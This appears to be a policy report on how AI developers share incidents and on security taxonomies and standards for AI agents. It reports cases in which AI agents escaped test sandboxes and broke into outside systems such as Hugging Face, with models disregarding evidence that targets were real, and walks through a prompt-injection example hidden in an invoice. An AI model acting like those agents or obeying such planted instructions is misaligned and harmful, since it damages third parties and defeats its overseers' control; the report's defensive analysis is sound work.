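It is not public whether the Frontier Model Forum ever passed on a warning. Anthropic says it began its review because of OpenAI's public announcement, and it used its own announcement to encourage other developers to do the same. If the Forum had passed on a useful warning in June, Anthropic would probably have started sooner. This is only an inference from one company's dates, and members may have exchanged details privately after 21 July. There also seems to be no public record of when OpenAI's and Meta's models broke into outside systems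 during Irregular's tests, or of when Irregular told Meta and Google. As of August, neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they notified regulators, according to The Record.

### Silos or slow detection

These dates could mean that the same failure repeated across companies because they did not share information. The shared victim is the best evidence for this. Anthropic's earliest known case in Irregular's tests was in January and Google's was in May. If the developers had compared test records, one of them might have spotted the problem in the spring.

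They could also mean that each company was slow to notice what its own agents had done, so there was little to share. The delays in Irregular's cases fit this explanation much better. Anthropic's models broke into real systems as early as April, but Anthropic did not find out for about three months. It then took three days, two of them a weekend, to tell Irregular. The January case went unnoticed for around seven months.

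Irregular argues that such incidents are hard to detect because the models are supposed to carry out attacks and their logs are full of suspicious activity. The incidents were also rare, with Anthropic's three original cases involving six runs, or about one in every 23,500 it searched. But Anthropic found all three within a day of starting, so they seem to have gone unnoticed mainly because nobody had looked. The search missed some records, including those of the January case. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass, and found no further cases as serious as these four.

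OpenAI's case better supports the silo explanation, because a team there saw unauthorised internet access eight weeks before the public heard of any. But the information was first siloed within the company, and the people in charge couldn't have warned Anthropic about something they hadn't understood themselves. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, better monitoring could have prevented the attack without help from competitors, but outsiders can't easily check the claim.

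If other developers had received a brief note in late May about the team's observation that agents were getting onto the internet from tests that should have been sealed, Anthropic could have searched for its own cases then and told the victims about the break-ins two months earlier. In July, it found those cases within three days of OpenAI's announcement. Irregular could also have cut off internet access before running more tests in June and July. We can't tell how many break-ins this would have prevented, because the dates of OpenAI's and Meta's cases at Irregular are missing. Anthropic might also have paid less attention to a brief note about odd behaviour than to news of an attack on a famous company.

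Most of the delay was therefore due to slow detection, partly because nobody had given the developers a reason to look. Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's announcement gave them one within about a week. This is an argument for sharing near misses, as the SAFE draft proposes.

Closed weights explain little about when the incidents became public. Anthropic, which sells only closed models, went public six days after identifying its three cases. The UK institute, which sells no products, did so seven days after detecting the activity of OpenAI's models. Meta and Google, which both publish some of their models' weights, confirmed their cases only after journalists had found out about them.

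Competition may explain more. OpenAI had already disclosed a worse incident, which made it less damaging for Anthropic to disclose a smaller one. Anthropic ended its announcement with a list of differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, most of which favored Anthropic. For example, it had found its incidents by looking for them, and its models hadn't needed a new vulnerability to reach the internet. Companies can evidently compete on how well they disclose incidents, at least when a rival has disclosed first.

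### What outside investigators could examine

On 24 July, OpenAI promised a technical report. The same day, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described the public pressure on the company to explain what had happened. OpenAI gave a talk on 5 August and published the 37-page report on 26 August. The report ends with a timeline of the agents' actions, many of them timed to the minute.

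On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study the risks of AI, published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the attack but leaves out the signals of May and June and the days in which OpenAI worked out that it was responsible. The investigators could therefore say a good deal about how the agents behaved, but the public still depends on OpenAI for information about who at the company knew what, and when.

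Anthropic agreed to broader terms with METR in September. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. In August, before METR had reported anything, Anthropic found the January case and identified its victim while assembling transcripts for METR to read. Reuters dates Anthropic's announcement to 9 September.

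Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because its models said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to disregard evidence that their targets were real. It said its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. This gives some support to the Forum's worry that short deadlines produce unreliable reports, but the victims needed to secure their systems and were better off with a prompt account, even a partly wrong one.

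The published details were also useful to competitors. Anthropic has built tests that recreate parts of its own incidents and of other incidents that companies disclosed during the summer, including one test inspired by the attack on Hugging Face. It also released the transcript of its most worrying case so other researchers could study it. No comparable account of Meta's case seems to exist. In a short statement in August, Meta confirmed that it was investigating and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

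OpenAI and Irregular have promised to handle the next incident better. Irregular wants organisations to have clearer ways to coordinate and to agree in advance on a framework for sharing evidence such as transcripts. OpenAI is writing an escalation protocol that will specify who decides whether to stop a test and who coordinates notices to affected parties. Its outline of the protocol doesn't mention warning other developers.

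## A common language for AI flaws and incidents

Irregular wants AI companies to agree in advance on a framework for sharing evidence, which would also require them to agree on terms for flaws and incidents. If three developers recorded the same kind of break-in as an "escaped agent", a "sandbox misconfiguration" and an "unauthorised network action", someone searching their records could easily miss that they had the same problem. SC Media's *Defend AI together, or fail alone*, a September 2026 commentary, argues that such inconsistent descriptions hide recurring failures.

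Ordinary cybersecurity once lacked agreed terms too. The 1998 report *A common language for computer security incidents* argued that, as a result, people couldn't combine or compare much of the security information they gathered. The CVE list of publicly known vulnerabilities appeared a year later.

### How software security describes a flaw

In the earlier example, a flaw in an image library lets a specially made picture run an attacker's code. Everybody can use the flaw's CVE identifier to refer to it unambiguously. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) classifies flaws by type, such as CWE-787 for a program that writes data outside the intended area of memory. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates their severity from 0 to 10. An analyst works out the score by answering set questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet and whether the victim has to open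 something. A company with a thousand unpatched flaws can then fix the most severe ones first.

Two other standards let computers exchange this kind of information. STIX is a format for describing threats as linked, machine-readable objects, and TAXII is a protocol for sending them between servers. If a bank learns that criminals are sending the malicious picture from a particular internet address, its software can write the address into a STIX object. Other banks' software can collect the object over TAXII and block the address before any employee reads about it. The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme works this way.

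This automation works only if the sender and the recipient call the library by the same name. Otherwise, the recipient's software can't detect that the warning applies.

### Catalogues of attacks on AI

The AI catalogue closest to these standards is ATLAS, from MITRE, the US non-profit that also operates CVE. ATLAS sorts attacks into tactics, such as gaining initial access to a system, and techniques for achieving them. MITRE publishes the data in STIX format, so security software can already read it.

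MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) counted 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. A later count by EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organisation, gives 57 case studies and 170 techniques, possibly including sub-techniques. Much of the growth came from one project with industry. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit it with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. The 16 companies they thank are mostly banks, security firms and consultancies, and include Microsoft but not Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. Those five may have helped in other ways, since anyone can propose an addition, but the project's named partners were mainly organisations that use or defend AI.

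ATLAS also grades each technique by the evidence for it. The grade "feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research setting. A security team that can't prepare for 170 attacks at once can use these grades to decide which to prepare for first.

Common names also let analysts compare incidents. In February 2026, MITRE mapped several incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to ATLAS techniques. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that the mapping let the team identify chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one may stop several different attacks.

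NIST, the US standards agency, has a more academic classification. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge of the model. It pairs each class with defences and discusses their limitations. The taxonomy is based on an extensive review of published research, so NIST could develop it without confidential data from closed developers. According to slides by Vassilev, the 2025 edition added an index so that people can refer precisely to particular attacks.

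OWASP, a volunteer community best known for its list of common security flaws in websites, also maintains a top-ten list for applications built on language models and another for agents. These lists help programmers set priorities. Prompt injection ranked first on the 2025 list for language models, and the security company CrowdStrike has its own scheme for classifying these attacks. It uses one code for how the malicious text reaches the model and another for the style of manipulation.

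### Records of what went wrong

Unlike a catalogue of attack types, an incident database records actual events. In September 2024, MITRE launched an AI Incident Sharing initiative, through which trusted contributors submit and receive anonymised data on incidents in real AI systems (MITRE, 2024). MITRE compares it to CVE, but CVE publicly names the affected products. Cunningham and Dotter describe a faster way of analysing new incidents but don't say how many incidents contributors have shared, so it is hard to know whether closed developers use the initiative.

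The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wants governments to collect comparable reports of AI incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects 29 criteria from 88 candidates in four existing schemes. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm.

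The AI system's name and version are optional, as are the steps to reproduce the incident. A developer needs these details to check whether its own model has the same flaw, though a government counting injuries can manage without them. Perset and colleagues thank experts from Microsoft and IBM, but none from Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. When they wrote, the OECD's incident monitor drew on news reports, so it could contain little that companies had kept secret.

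At the AI Incident Database, volunteers and staff review submissions about harm or near harm from AI. The incidents vary widely. Incident 1697, shown on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page in September 2026, concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. This was a serious abuse, but a model developer could learn almost nothing from it about defending a chatbot. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, fits developers' needs better because it also records flaws that nobody has exploited and classifies them as problems of security, ethics or performance.

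*AI Hacking Incidents* instead covers attacks in which criminals or spies used AI. By 17 November 2026 it had 289 entries, but only 119 included the model's name. It grades 146 entries as confirmed, which can mean that the model's provider reported the misuse from its own usage records. Developers of open-weight models usually don't have such records.

### One hidden instruction, many descriptions

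Suppose a company has an AI agent that reads invoices and can send email. A criminal submits an invoice with an instruction in white text to send the company's customer list to an outside address. Nobody at the company sees the instruction, and the agent follows it in some runs but not in others.

| Scheme | How it describes the flaw or event | What that description leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | An identifier for one vendor's product | Which other products have the same weakness |
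| CWE | CWE-1427, failure to neutralise input used in a prompt | The product and the damage |
| CVSS | A number from 0 to 10 | How often the attack works |
| ATLAS | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection | The product and the damage |
| NIST's taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection | The product and the damage |
| OWASP, language models | LLM01, prompt injection | Whether the text came from the user or a document |
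| OWASP, agents | ASI01, agent goal hijack | How the instruction reached the agent |
| CrowdStrike | One code for delivery, one for wording | The product and the damage |
| OECD | A type of harm and a severity level | The attack technique, unless the reporter describes it |

The ATLAS and NIST definitions are almost identical. The ATLAS definition, reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect*, covers malicious prompts that reach a model through a separate data source, such as a database or website. Software could easily translate the ATLAS code into LLM01, but not the reverse, because LLM01 also covers malicious instructions that users type directly.

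D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, connects attacks to defences through the files, processes and other digital objects that both involve. It lists no such objects for indirect prompt injection yet, so a security team that looks up the technique still can't use D3FEND to find defences automatically. MITRE invites readers to contribute objects on the technique's page.

The worst disagreement is about whether the event counts as the relevant kind of incident. The OECD would probably count it as an incident if the customer list leaked and caused harm, and as a hazard if the agent ignored the instruction but could plausibly have obeyed. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. An action caused by prompt injection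 counts as instructed, because an adversary directed it, so the leak would not be a control incident. It could still be a cybersecurity incident under NIST's older definition.

The agencies' distinction is sensible because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and preventing that requires different measures from keeping criminals' text out of invoices. But an investigator has to know the cause of an incident before choosing its category. As SC Media points out, an agent may have read a malicious instruction on somebody else's webpage, which can later change or disappear. An investigator who can't recover the page might wrongly conclude that the agent acted on its own.

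OpenAI has added misalignment as a further category. THE Journal's *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) describes the company's framework for publishing such cases, which covers unauthorised actions and failures that cast doubt on its published safety claims. A case needn't have caused harm or be part of a pattern. The published cases are a useful source of near misses, but OpenAI cautions that individual reports don't show how common a problem is. If other developers adopt different criteria, nobody will be able to compare companies by counting their reports.

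### What only the developer knows

Even if everyone used the same name for the invoice attack, another developer would want four details before deciding how much to worry. The next table assumes that the agent uses a closed model and that a researcher has reproduced the attack through the API.

| Detail | Place in the OECD framework | What the researcher can supply | What the model's developer can supply |
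|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Optional field | The version name, if the API shows one | The exact version and the date of every change |
| Filter in use | No specific field | A guess based on which prompts fail | Its own filters, and whether they reacted |
| Success rate | No specific field | The rate in her own tests | The rate in its tests, and signs of attempts in its logs |
| Reach | Optional fields for breadth of deployment and people affected | Very little | How many customers use that version |

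The developer may not be able to see which tools a customer has connected to the agent, or a filter that the customer runs separately. The customer knows both, but may not know of the other companies using the same model. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other suppliers may each control some of the necessary records. Participants in a NIST workshop wanted contracts to specify in advance who must notify whom and who must hand over evidence.

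Open weights would help with the first three details. The researcher could switch a filter on and off and publish a success rate that others could check. But reach would be harder to measure. If the invoice attack worked on a popular open-weight model, perhaps nobody could say how many businesses were exposed.

### Why severity scores fit AI badly

CVSS works best when a flaw behaves the same way each time. An attacker may need special conditions to exploit the image library, but once those conditions hold, the result is usually predictable. The invoice attack, by contrast, might work only twice in a hundred attempts. If each attempt is independent, a tester who tries it 20 times has about a 67% chance of never seeing it work, and she may report that the product is safe. A criminal who sends 100 such invoices has about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). An attack with a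 low success rate can therefore still pose a high risk, which is not visible in a single score.

Unannounced changes to a hosted model can also make a score outdated. A developer might mostly fix a flaw, then accidentally reintroduce it a few days later while making the model more helpful.

Finally, the damage depends on what the agent can do. If it can only summarise invoices, the hidden line may produce a strange summary. With access to email, it can leak the customer list, and with access to a bank account, it can pay the criminal. Flaws in ordinary software libraries also do more damage in some products than in others, and CVSS lets users adjust a score for their own circumstances. But a customer can give an agent a new tool in a few minutes, and the old score is then out of date.

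The OECD's severity levels run from hazard to disaster and depend largely on how much harm has occurred or could occur. CVSS rates a flaw whether or not anyone has exploited it, so the invoice attack could have a high CVSS score but count only as a hazard under the OECD framework. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations establish severity scoring for control incidents, but leave common severity scores to future work.

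OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is an attempt to adapt CVSS to agents. According to Spektion, a security company, AIVSS starts with the CVSS base score of a published CVE, then takes account of the agent's abilities, the level of threat and any mitigations. OWASP intends the score to inform decisions about whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it. AIVSS was still at version 0.8 in mid-2026.

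Taking the agent's abilities into account is a clear improvement, because the invoice agent should get a higher score when it has access to a bank account. The base score is less satisfactory, because many jailbreaks have no CVE to take it from, and neither did the flaw that Aonan Guan reported to three companies. Scorers could estimate it, but their estimates may differ, which would make the final scores differ too. The mitigation factor has a similar weakness, since outsiders may not know which filters a closed developer uses or how well they work.

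OWASP could check whether such differences matter by having several independent teams score the same 20 flaws. Half the teams would get only what an API customer can see, and the rest would also get the developer's records. If scores varied widely even among teams with the records, the scoring rules would need more work. If they varied widely only among teams without the records, secrecy would be the more likely cause.

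### How much secrecy is to blame

OWASP, MITRE, NIST and CrowdStrike named indirect prompt injection differently because they wanted the names for different purposes, and each could publish its scheme without asking the others. Publishing the weights of every model wouldn't make them choose one name. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the differences, since researchers have openly studied the attack for years and anyone with a chatbot and a document can try it.

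The history of CVE is further evidence against Wong's claim that closed development impedes interoperable frameworks. Microsoft keeps the source code of Windows secret, but flaws in Windows have CVE identifiers, CWE types and CVSS scores like any others. Common descriptions of flaws can therefore develop for closed products when their vendors take part. They also take time to develop, and language-model agents are still new. Practitioners at Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy that recommends assessing ATLAS, have found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise (Thoughtworks, 2026).

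Secrecy is a much better explanation for why records are incomplete, especially about filters and success rates. It may also delay the naming of new kinds of flaw. If six developers have each seen the same unfamiliar failure once, and none has published it, MITRE has no reason to add it to ATLAS. How often this happens is unknown, because the evidence would be in the developers' private records.

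NIST is trying to improve both the terms and the records. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026; "SI" stands for super intelligence) summarises a meeting of more than 400 people in May 2026. Participants asked for common reporting formats and consistent terms, according to ExecutiveGov. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says that NIST may divide its revised guidance on incident response into two parts, one for cybersecurity incidents and one for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, such as a bad chatbot answer that didn't result from hacking.

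The White House task force has also discussed national reporting standards. A standard could close part of the gap without making companies reveal their filters. For the invoice attack, a developer could report the model's version, whether a filter was on, the attack's success rate (4 of 200 attempts), and the number of customers who used the affected version (between 1,000 and 10,000). Competitors would learn enough to decide whether to test their own agents, but the report would give the criminal little help in getting past the filter.

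## Security controls and protocols that work across developers

A shared report format lets a developer learn that another company's invoice agent leaked a customer list. A security standard sets out what every developer should do to prevent such a leak. The last part of Wong's claim is that closed development hinders common frameworks like these.

### From an incident to a test

A standard for the invoice agent would begin with someone noticing that the agent had obeyed an instruction hidden in an invoice. The standard's writers would ask why this did so much damage and choose a control to prevent it, such as giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. They would word the control as a requirement that a company can clearly meet or fail, then design a conformity test that an assessor who has never seen the product can carry out. The assessor might compare the agent's permissions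 with its documented tasks, then plant instructions in some test invoices.

The European standards body ETSI splits this work across three documents. EN 304 223 contains the requirements, a second gives examples such as a hospital chatbot, and a third explains how to check conformity. A draft European standard, prEN 18282, puts most of this work in one document. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a company using it would identify vulnerabilities and threats, decide which risks matter, choose measures against them, test those measures against acceptance criteria, and document the results.

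Private evidence is a bigger problem for the tests than for the controls. Public research on prompt injection is enough to show why an agent needs limited permissions, but designing a good test requires knowing how often attacks succeed. If the invoice attack works in 2% of attempts, as before, a tester needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. If it works in 0.5% of attempts, she needs 598. A committee that doesn't know which rate is typical can't sensibly decide how many attempts to require.

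Independent researchers can measure some of these rates, but a committee also needs the developers' records of real attacks to decide which tests to prioritize.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires developers to test every model they release as part of a security assessment, but doesn't set a required number of attempts or a pass mark. A lack of evidence may be one reason. Another is that the standard covers systems as different as fraud detectors and chatbots, so no single number would suit them all.

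### The main frameworks in late 2026

Most of the main frameworks come from official standards bodies, but two come from industry groups. One group is the Cloud Security Alliance, best known for its security checklists for cloud computing. The other is the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which companies including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI founded in July 2024.

| Framework | Scope | Who writes it | Legal force | State in late 2026 |
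|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile | Securing AI, defending with it, and resisting attacks that use it | NIST | Voluntary | Preliminary draft |
| Control overlays for AI | Security controls for five uses of AI, two of them involving agents | NIST | Voluntary for companies | Outline for one use |
| EN 304 223 | Security of AI systems from design to disposal | ETSI, building on UK government documents | Voluntary | Published December 2025 |
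| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | International standards bodies ISO and IEC | Voluntary; auditors can certify compliance | Published December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Attacks on AI systems and ways to deal with them | ISO and IEC | Voluntary guidance | Published October 2026 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for companies that provide AI systems | European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | Voluntary, but helps to show compliance with the EU AI Act | Applicable since October 2026 |
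| prEN 18282 | Security of high-risk AI systems | CEN and CENELEC | None yet | Draft |
| AI Controls Matrix | 243 control objectives for AI services | Cloud Security Alliance | Voluntary | Published July 2025 |
| CoSAI guidance | Topics such as AI supply chains and the secure design of agents | Member companies | Voluntary | Published in parts |

The two European standards for the AI Act have the clearest route to legal force. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the Act, arranges for a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written to support the Act, and it became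 applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). However, EN 18286 is about quality management, so a company could follow it carefully and still sell an agent that obeys instructions a stranger put in an invoice.

The standard that deals with such attacks is prEN 18282, and the public could comment on the draft until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure to speed up AI standards by letting them skip the usual final vote if the consultation goes well. The committee would then deal with any comments in the next version, so the first edition could contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

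The hurry is understandable. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledges that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

NIST has also been slow. It planned to publish a first draft of its control overlays in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. At the start of December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still offered only an outline from January, covering predictive AI such as software that screens job applicants. NIST also planned to release a fuller draft of its Cyber AI Profile in 2026, but in mid-November its *Cyber SI Profile* listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

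The profile's new name comes from an executive order that requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST hasn't changed its older documents, so it now uses both terms for the same technology, while ETSI and ISO still use the old one, a small example of terminology diverging for political reasons.

ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years to write. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on an independent specialist's website, the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page of advice on each. It concentrates on deliberate attacks that worry an AI system's owner and largely leaves out accidents, insiders and threats to third parties. It would therefore have been of limited use in the summer of 2026, when developers' own agents broke into other organisations' computers.

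There is more evidence that organisations publish frameworks than that anyone uses them. The best-documented use is of ISO/IEC 42001, because companies often announce their certification. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, so a developer can evidently keep its weights closed and still undergo an outside audit. But the auditors assess how a company manages AI, and a certificate doesn't show that its model resists jailbreaks. The Cloud Security Alliance lets companies publish self-assessments against its controls matrix. Customers can compare these, but they have to trust the companies' answers. In *A world first* (2026), ETSI promises that EN 304 223 will lower compliance costs and improve interoperability, but it gives no adoption figures.

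The European bodies and NIST have to consult widely and win agreement, which takes time whatever the subject, so closed development doesn't obviously explain their delays. Better incident data might have shortened some of their discussions, but there is no good evidence of how much.

### Limits on an agent's permissions

Permissions are a good test of whether the frameworks agree, because many of the worst things an agent can do depend on its permissions. For example, an invoice agent might be able to look up its company's customers, read invoices from strangers and email suppliers.

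Under ETSI's standard, both the developer and the company that runs an AI system must ensure that the system's permissions on other systems are "only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". If an agent's job is to check invoices and email suppliers, the company couldn't give it access to a bank account, but the agent could keep its access to email as long as someone had assessed the risk.

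NIST had a similar rule long before language models. Its SP 800-53 catalogue includes a least-privilege control, AC-6, which limits people, and programs acting for them, to the access their tasks require. An overlay adapts such controls to a particular technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that organisations can do this by modifying a control, adding guidance and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open. An overlay for agents might specify that an agent may email only approved addresses. NIST has proposed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents but hasn't published drafts of either.

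The Frontier Model Forum gives more specific advice. In his June 2026 testimony, Meserole warned of the "lethal trifecta", Simon Willison's term for three properties that together make an agent especially dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The invoice agent has all three. Meserole suggests that, for riskier uses, no single agent should have them all at once.

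The company could follow this advice by using two agents. The first would read each invoice and pass on only the amount, the date and a supplier number. The second could look up customers and send email but would never see the invoice's text, so an instruction hidden there couldn't reach it. But the second agent also couldn't answer a supplier's unusual question. Meserole acknowledges this trade-off between security and usability.

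The three versions share a principle and differ mainly in detail. ETSI has also mapped its requirements to NIST's Cyber AI Profile, Singapore's AI security guidelines and the EU AI Act, so a company can reuse some of its work on one framework for another. Closed development hasn't prevented a common rule here. Willison published his idea on his blog, and the closed developers' industry body took it up without needing anyone's secret incident records.

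The rule is sometimes harder to apply to closed models. A company that buys access to one can limit the tools it connects to the model, but may not know when a new version starts using those tools differently. ETSI's standard, which covers both proprietary and open-source models, partly addresses this. System operators must tell users before updating the model. Developers should help operators evaluate changes, for example by offering early access to new versions, and must tell them about any threats the developers can't resolve. As with the CVE rules, information is shared along the supply chain and not with competitors.

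The companies that most need a good framework may also not follow it. ETSI's standard requires developers to separate their development environments from other systems and to minimize permissions there. The standard was about seven months old when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI wasn't obliged to follow it because compliance is voluntary.

### Ten definitions of AI risk

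In April 2026, seven organisations behind public AI security frameworks formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) because new guidance was appearing faster than anyone was coordinating it. The members include NIST, OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance, CoSAI and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Their announcement (GlobeNewswire, 2026) describes a practitioner who opens ten documents from ten respected bodies and finds ten different definitions of "AI risk".

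Rob T. Lee of SANS said in the announcement that conflicting guidance had been slowing defenders down for two years. This is fairly credible, since MOSAIC's founders are partly criticising their own work. Their statistics are less convincing. In a SANS survey, 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats, and 27% reported breaches linked to such gaps. Organisations might have the same skills shortage even if everyone used one framework.

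MOSAIC's members want to agree on definitions of safety, security and risk, tell each other what they are working on, and link equivalent controls in different standards, but they don't plan to write another framework. The OWASP AI Exchange, which convened the meeting, contributed a taxonomy for linking the controls. If it works, someone looking up least privilege in NIST's catalogue could go straight to the matching ETSI requirement.

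All the documents MOSAIC wants to connect are public or for sale, so the organisations that wrote them could have compared them at any time. Lee said that, apart from some one-on-one collaborations, this was the first time the organisations had worked on the problem together. Secret weights didn't cause this lack of coordination, or the competing names for prompt injection. But better evidence of which controls stop real attacks would make the members' task easier, because ten bodies that agree on a definition may still disagree about which control a small company should buy first.

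### Secret models with public connections

Closed developers have shared a good deal of security material. Google published its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), a set of principles for protecting AI systems, in 2023. Two years later it donated the data from SAIF's map of AI risks to CoSAI, where competitors can help develop it. A European standard from ETSI cites a guide to SAIF, OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, Nvidia's software for restricting a model's behaviour and an Amazon white paper. The standard therefore draws partly on work by closed developers, although companies don't need any of these documents to comply with it.

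CoSAI is also evidence that these companies can work on security with strong supporters of open models, since Nvidia was a founding member too. CoSAI may have attracted companies that stayed out of Nvidia's alliance because contributing general guidance is much easier than reporting their own agents' mistakes.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI applications to tools and data, is probably the most successful standard that an AI developer has given away. Without a common protocol, developers would have to build 500 separate connections to link five AI applications to 100 tools, one for each pair. With a common protocol, each application and each tool needs to support it only once, for a total of 105 implementations.

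Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 under an open-source licence, so competitors could use and change it without paying. OpenAI and Google announced support for it within about six months. In December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block as part of the Linux Foundation. Google donated Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents communicate with one another, to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. Two of the best-known protocols for agents come from companies whose leading models are closed.

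These companies also had commercial reasons to share a protocol. Claude is more useful to customers when it works with their calendars and databases, and toolmakers are more likely to support a protocol that also works with ChatGPT. A company can profit from giving away the protocol while selling access to the model. The shared protocol is a strong counterexample to the idea that closed development inherently prevents interoperability.

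MCP is a weaker counterexample on security because it is mainly a way to connect systems. In the 2025 versions of the specification, authorisation was optional, so a developer could follow the protocol and still build a server that didn't check who was using it. The invoice agent could reach the customer list and the email system through MCP, but someone would still have to decide whether to allow it that access.

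When many developers adopt the same protocol, a flaw in software built for it can also affect users of many applications. In July 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed a critical flaw in mcp-remote, a program that lets AI applications reach MCP servers on other computers. If a user connected to a malicious server, its operator could run commands on the user's machine. People had downloaded the program more than 437,000 times and used it with applications from several companies. The flaw was in the program, not the protocol, but the program was popular because so many applications had adopted the protocol.

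Sharing code also made it simpler to warn users. Unlike a jailbreak that works on several models, the flaw got a single identifier, CVE-2025-6514, and a new version of mcp-remote fixed it for everyone who updated, whichever company's model they used. Standard connections expose more people to a single flaw, but they also let those people refer to it by the same name and often fix it the same way.

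Standards for agents are still developing. In February 2026 NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative for secure and interoperable agents. Meserole points out that familiar controls work better on some parts of an agent than on others. The model and the software around it fail in ways that are hard to predict, but an operator can put firm limits on the computer where the agent runs and on the tools it can call. A standard can therefore set strict requirements for permissions even if nobody can guarantee how the model will respond to a hidden instruction.

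### Can a reader rank two models?

Frameworks are least compatible where each developer decides how dangerous its own models are. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. The table summarises OpenAI's April 2025 version and Anthropic's May 2025 version.

| Capability | OpenAI | Anthropic |
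|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower threshold | High: gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with tools available in 2021 | CBRN-3: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to deploy them |
| Biology, upper threshold | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention | CBRN-4: substantially improves the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme |
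| Cyber, lower threshold | High: removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | No formal threshold |
| Cyber, upper threshold | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | No formal threshold |

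The lower biology thresholds, Anthropic's CBRN-3 and OpenAI's High, are close enough for a rough comparison. Both concern help for people with limited training. But Anthropic's includes deploying a weapon, while OpenAI's covers only creating one, and only OpenAI specifies 2021 tools as the baseline. If a model could help someone produce a pathogen but not spread it, OpenAI might rate it High, while Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it fell short of CBRN-3.

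The upper biology thresholds are harder to compare because they concern different users, and neither is simply higher than the other. A model that does all the laboratory work for an amateur would be Critical under OpenAI's definition. Anthropic's threshold concerns a government team that already has good scientists, and the same model might offer that team little. Another model might save the team a year without being able to do the whole job alone.

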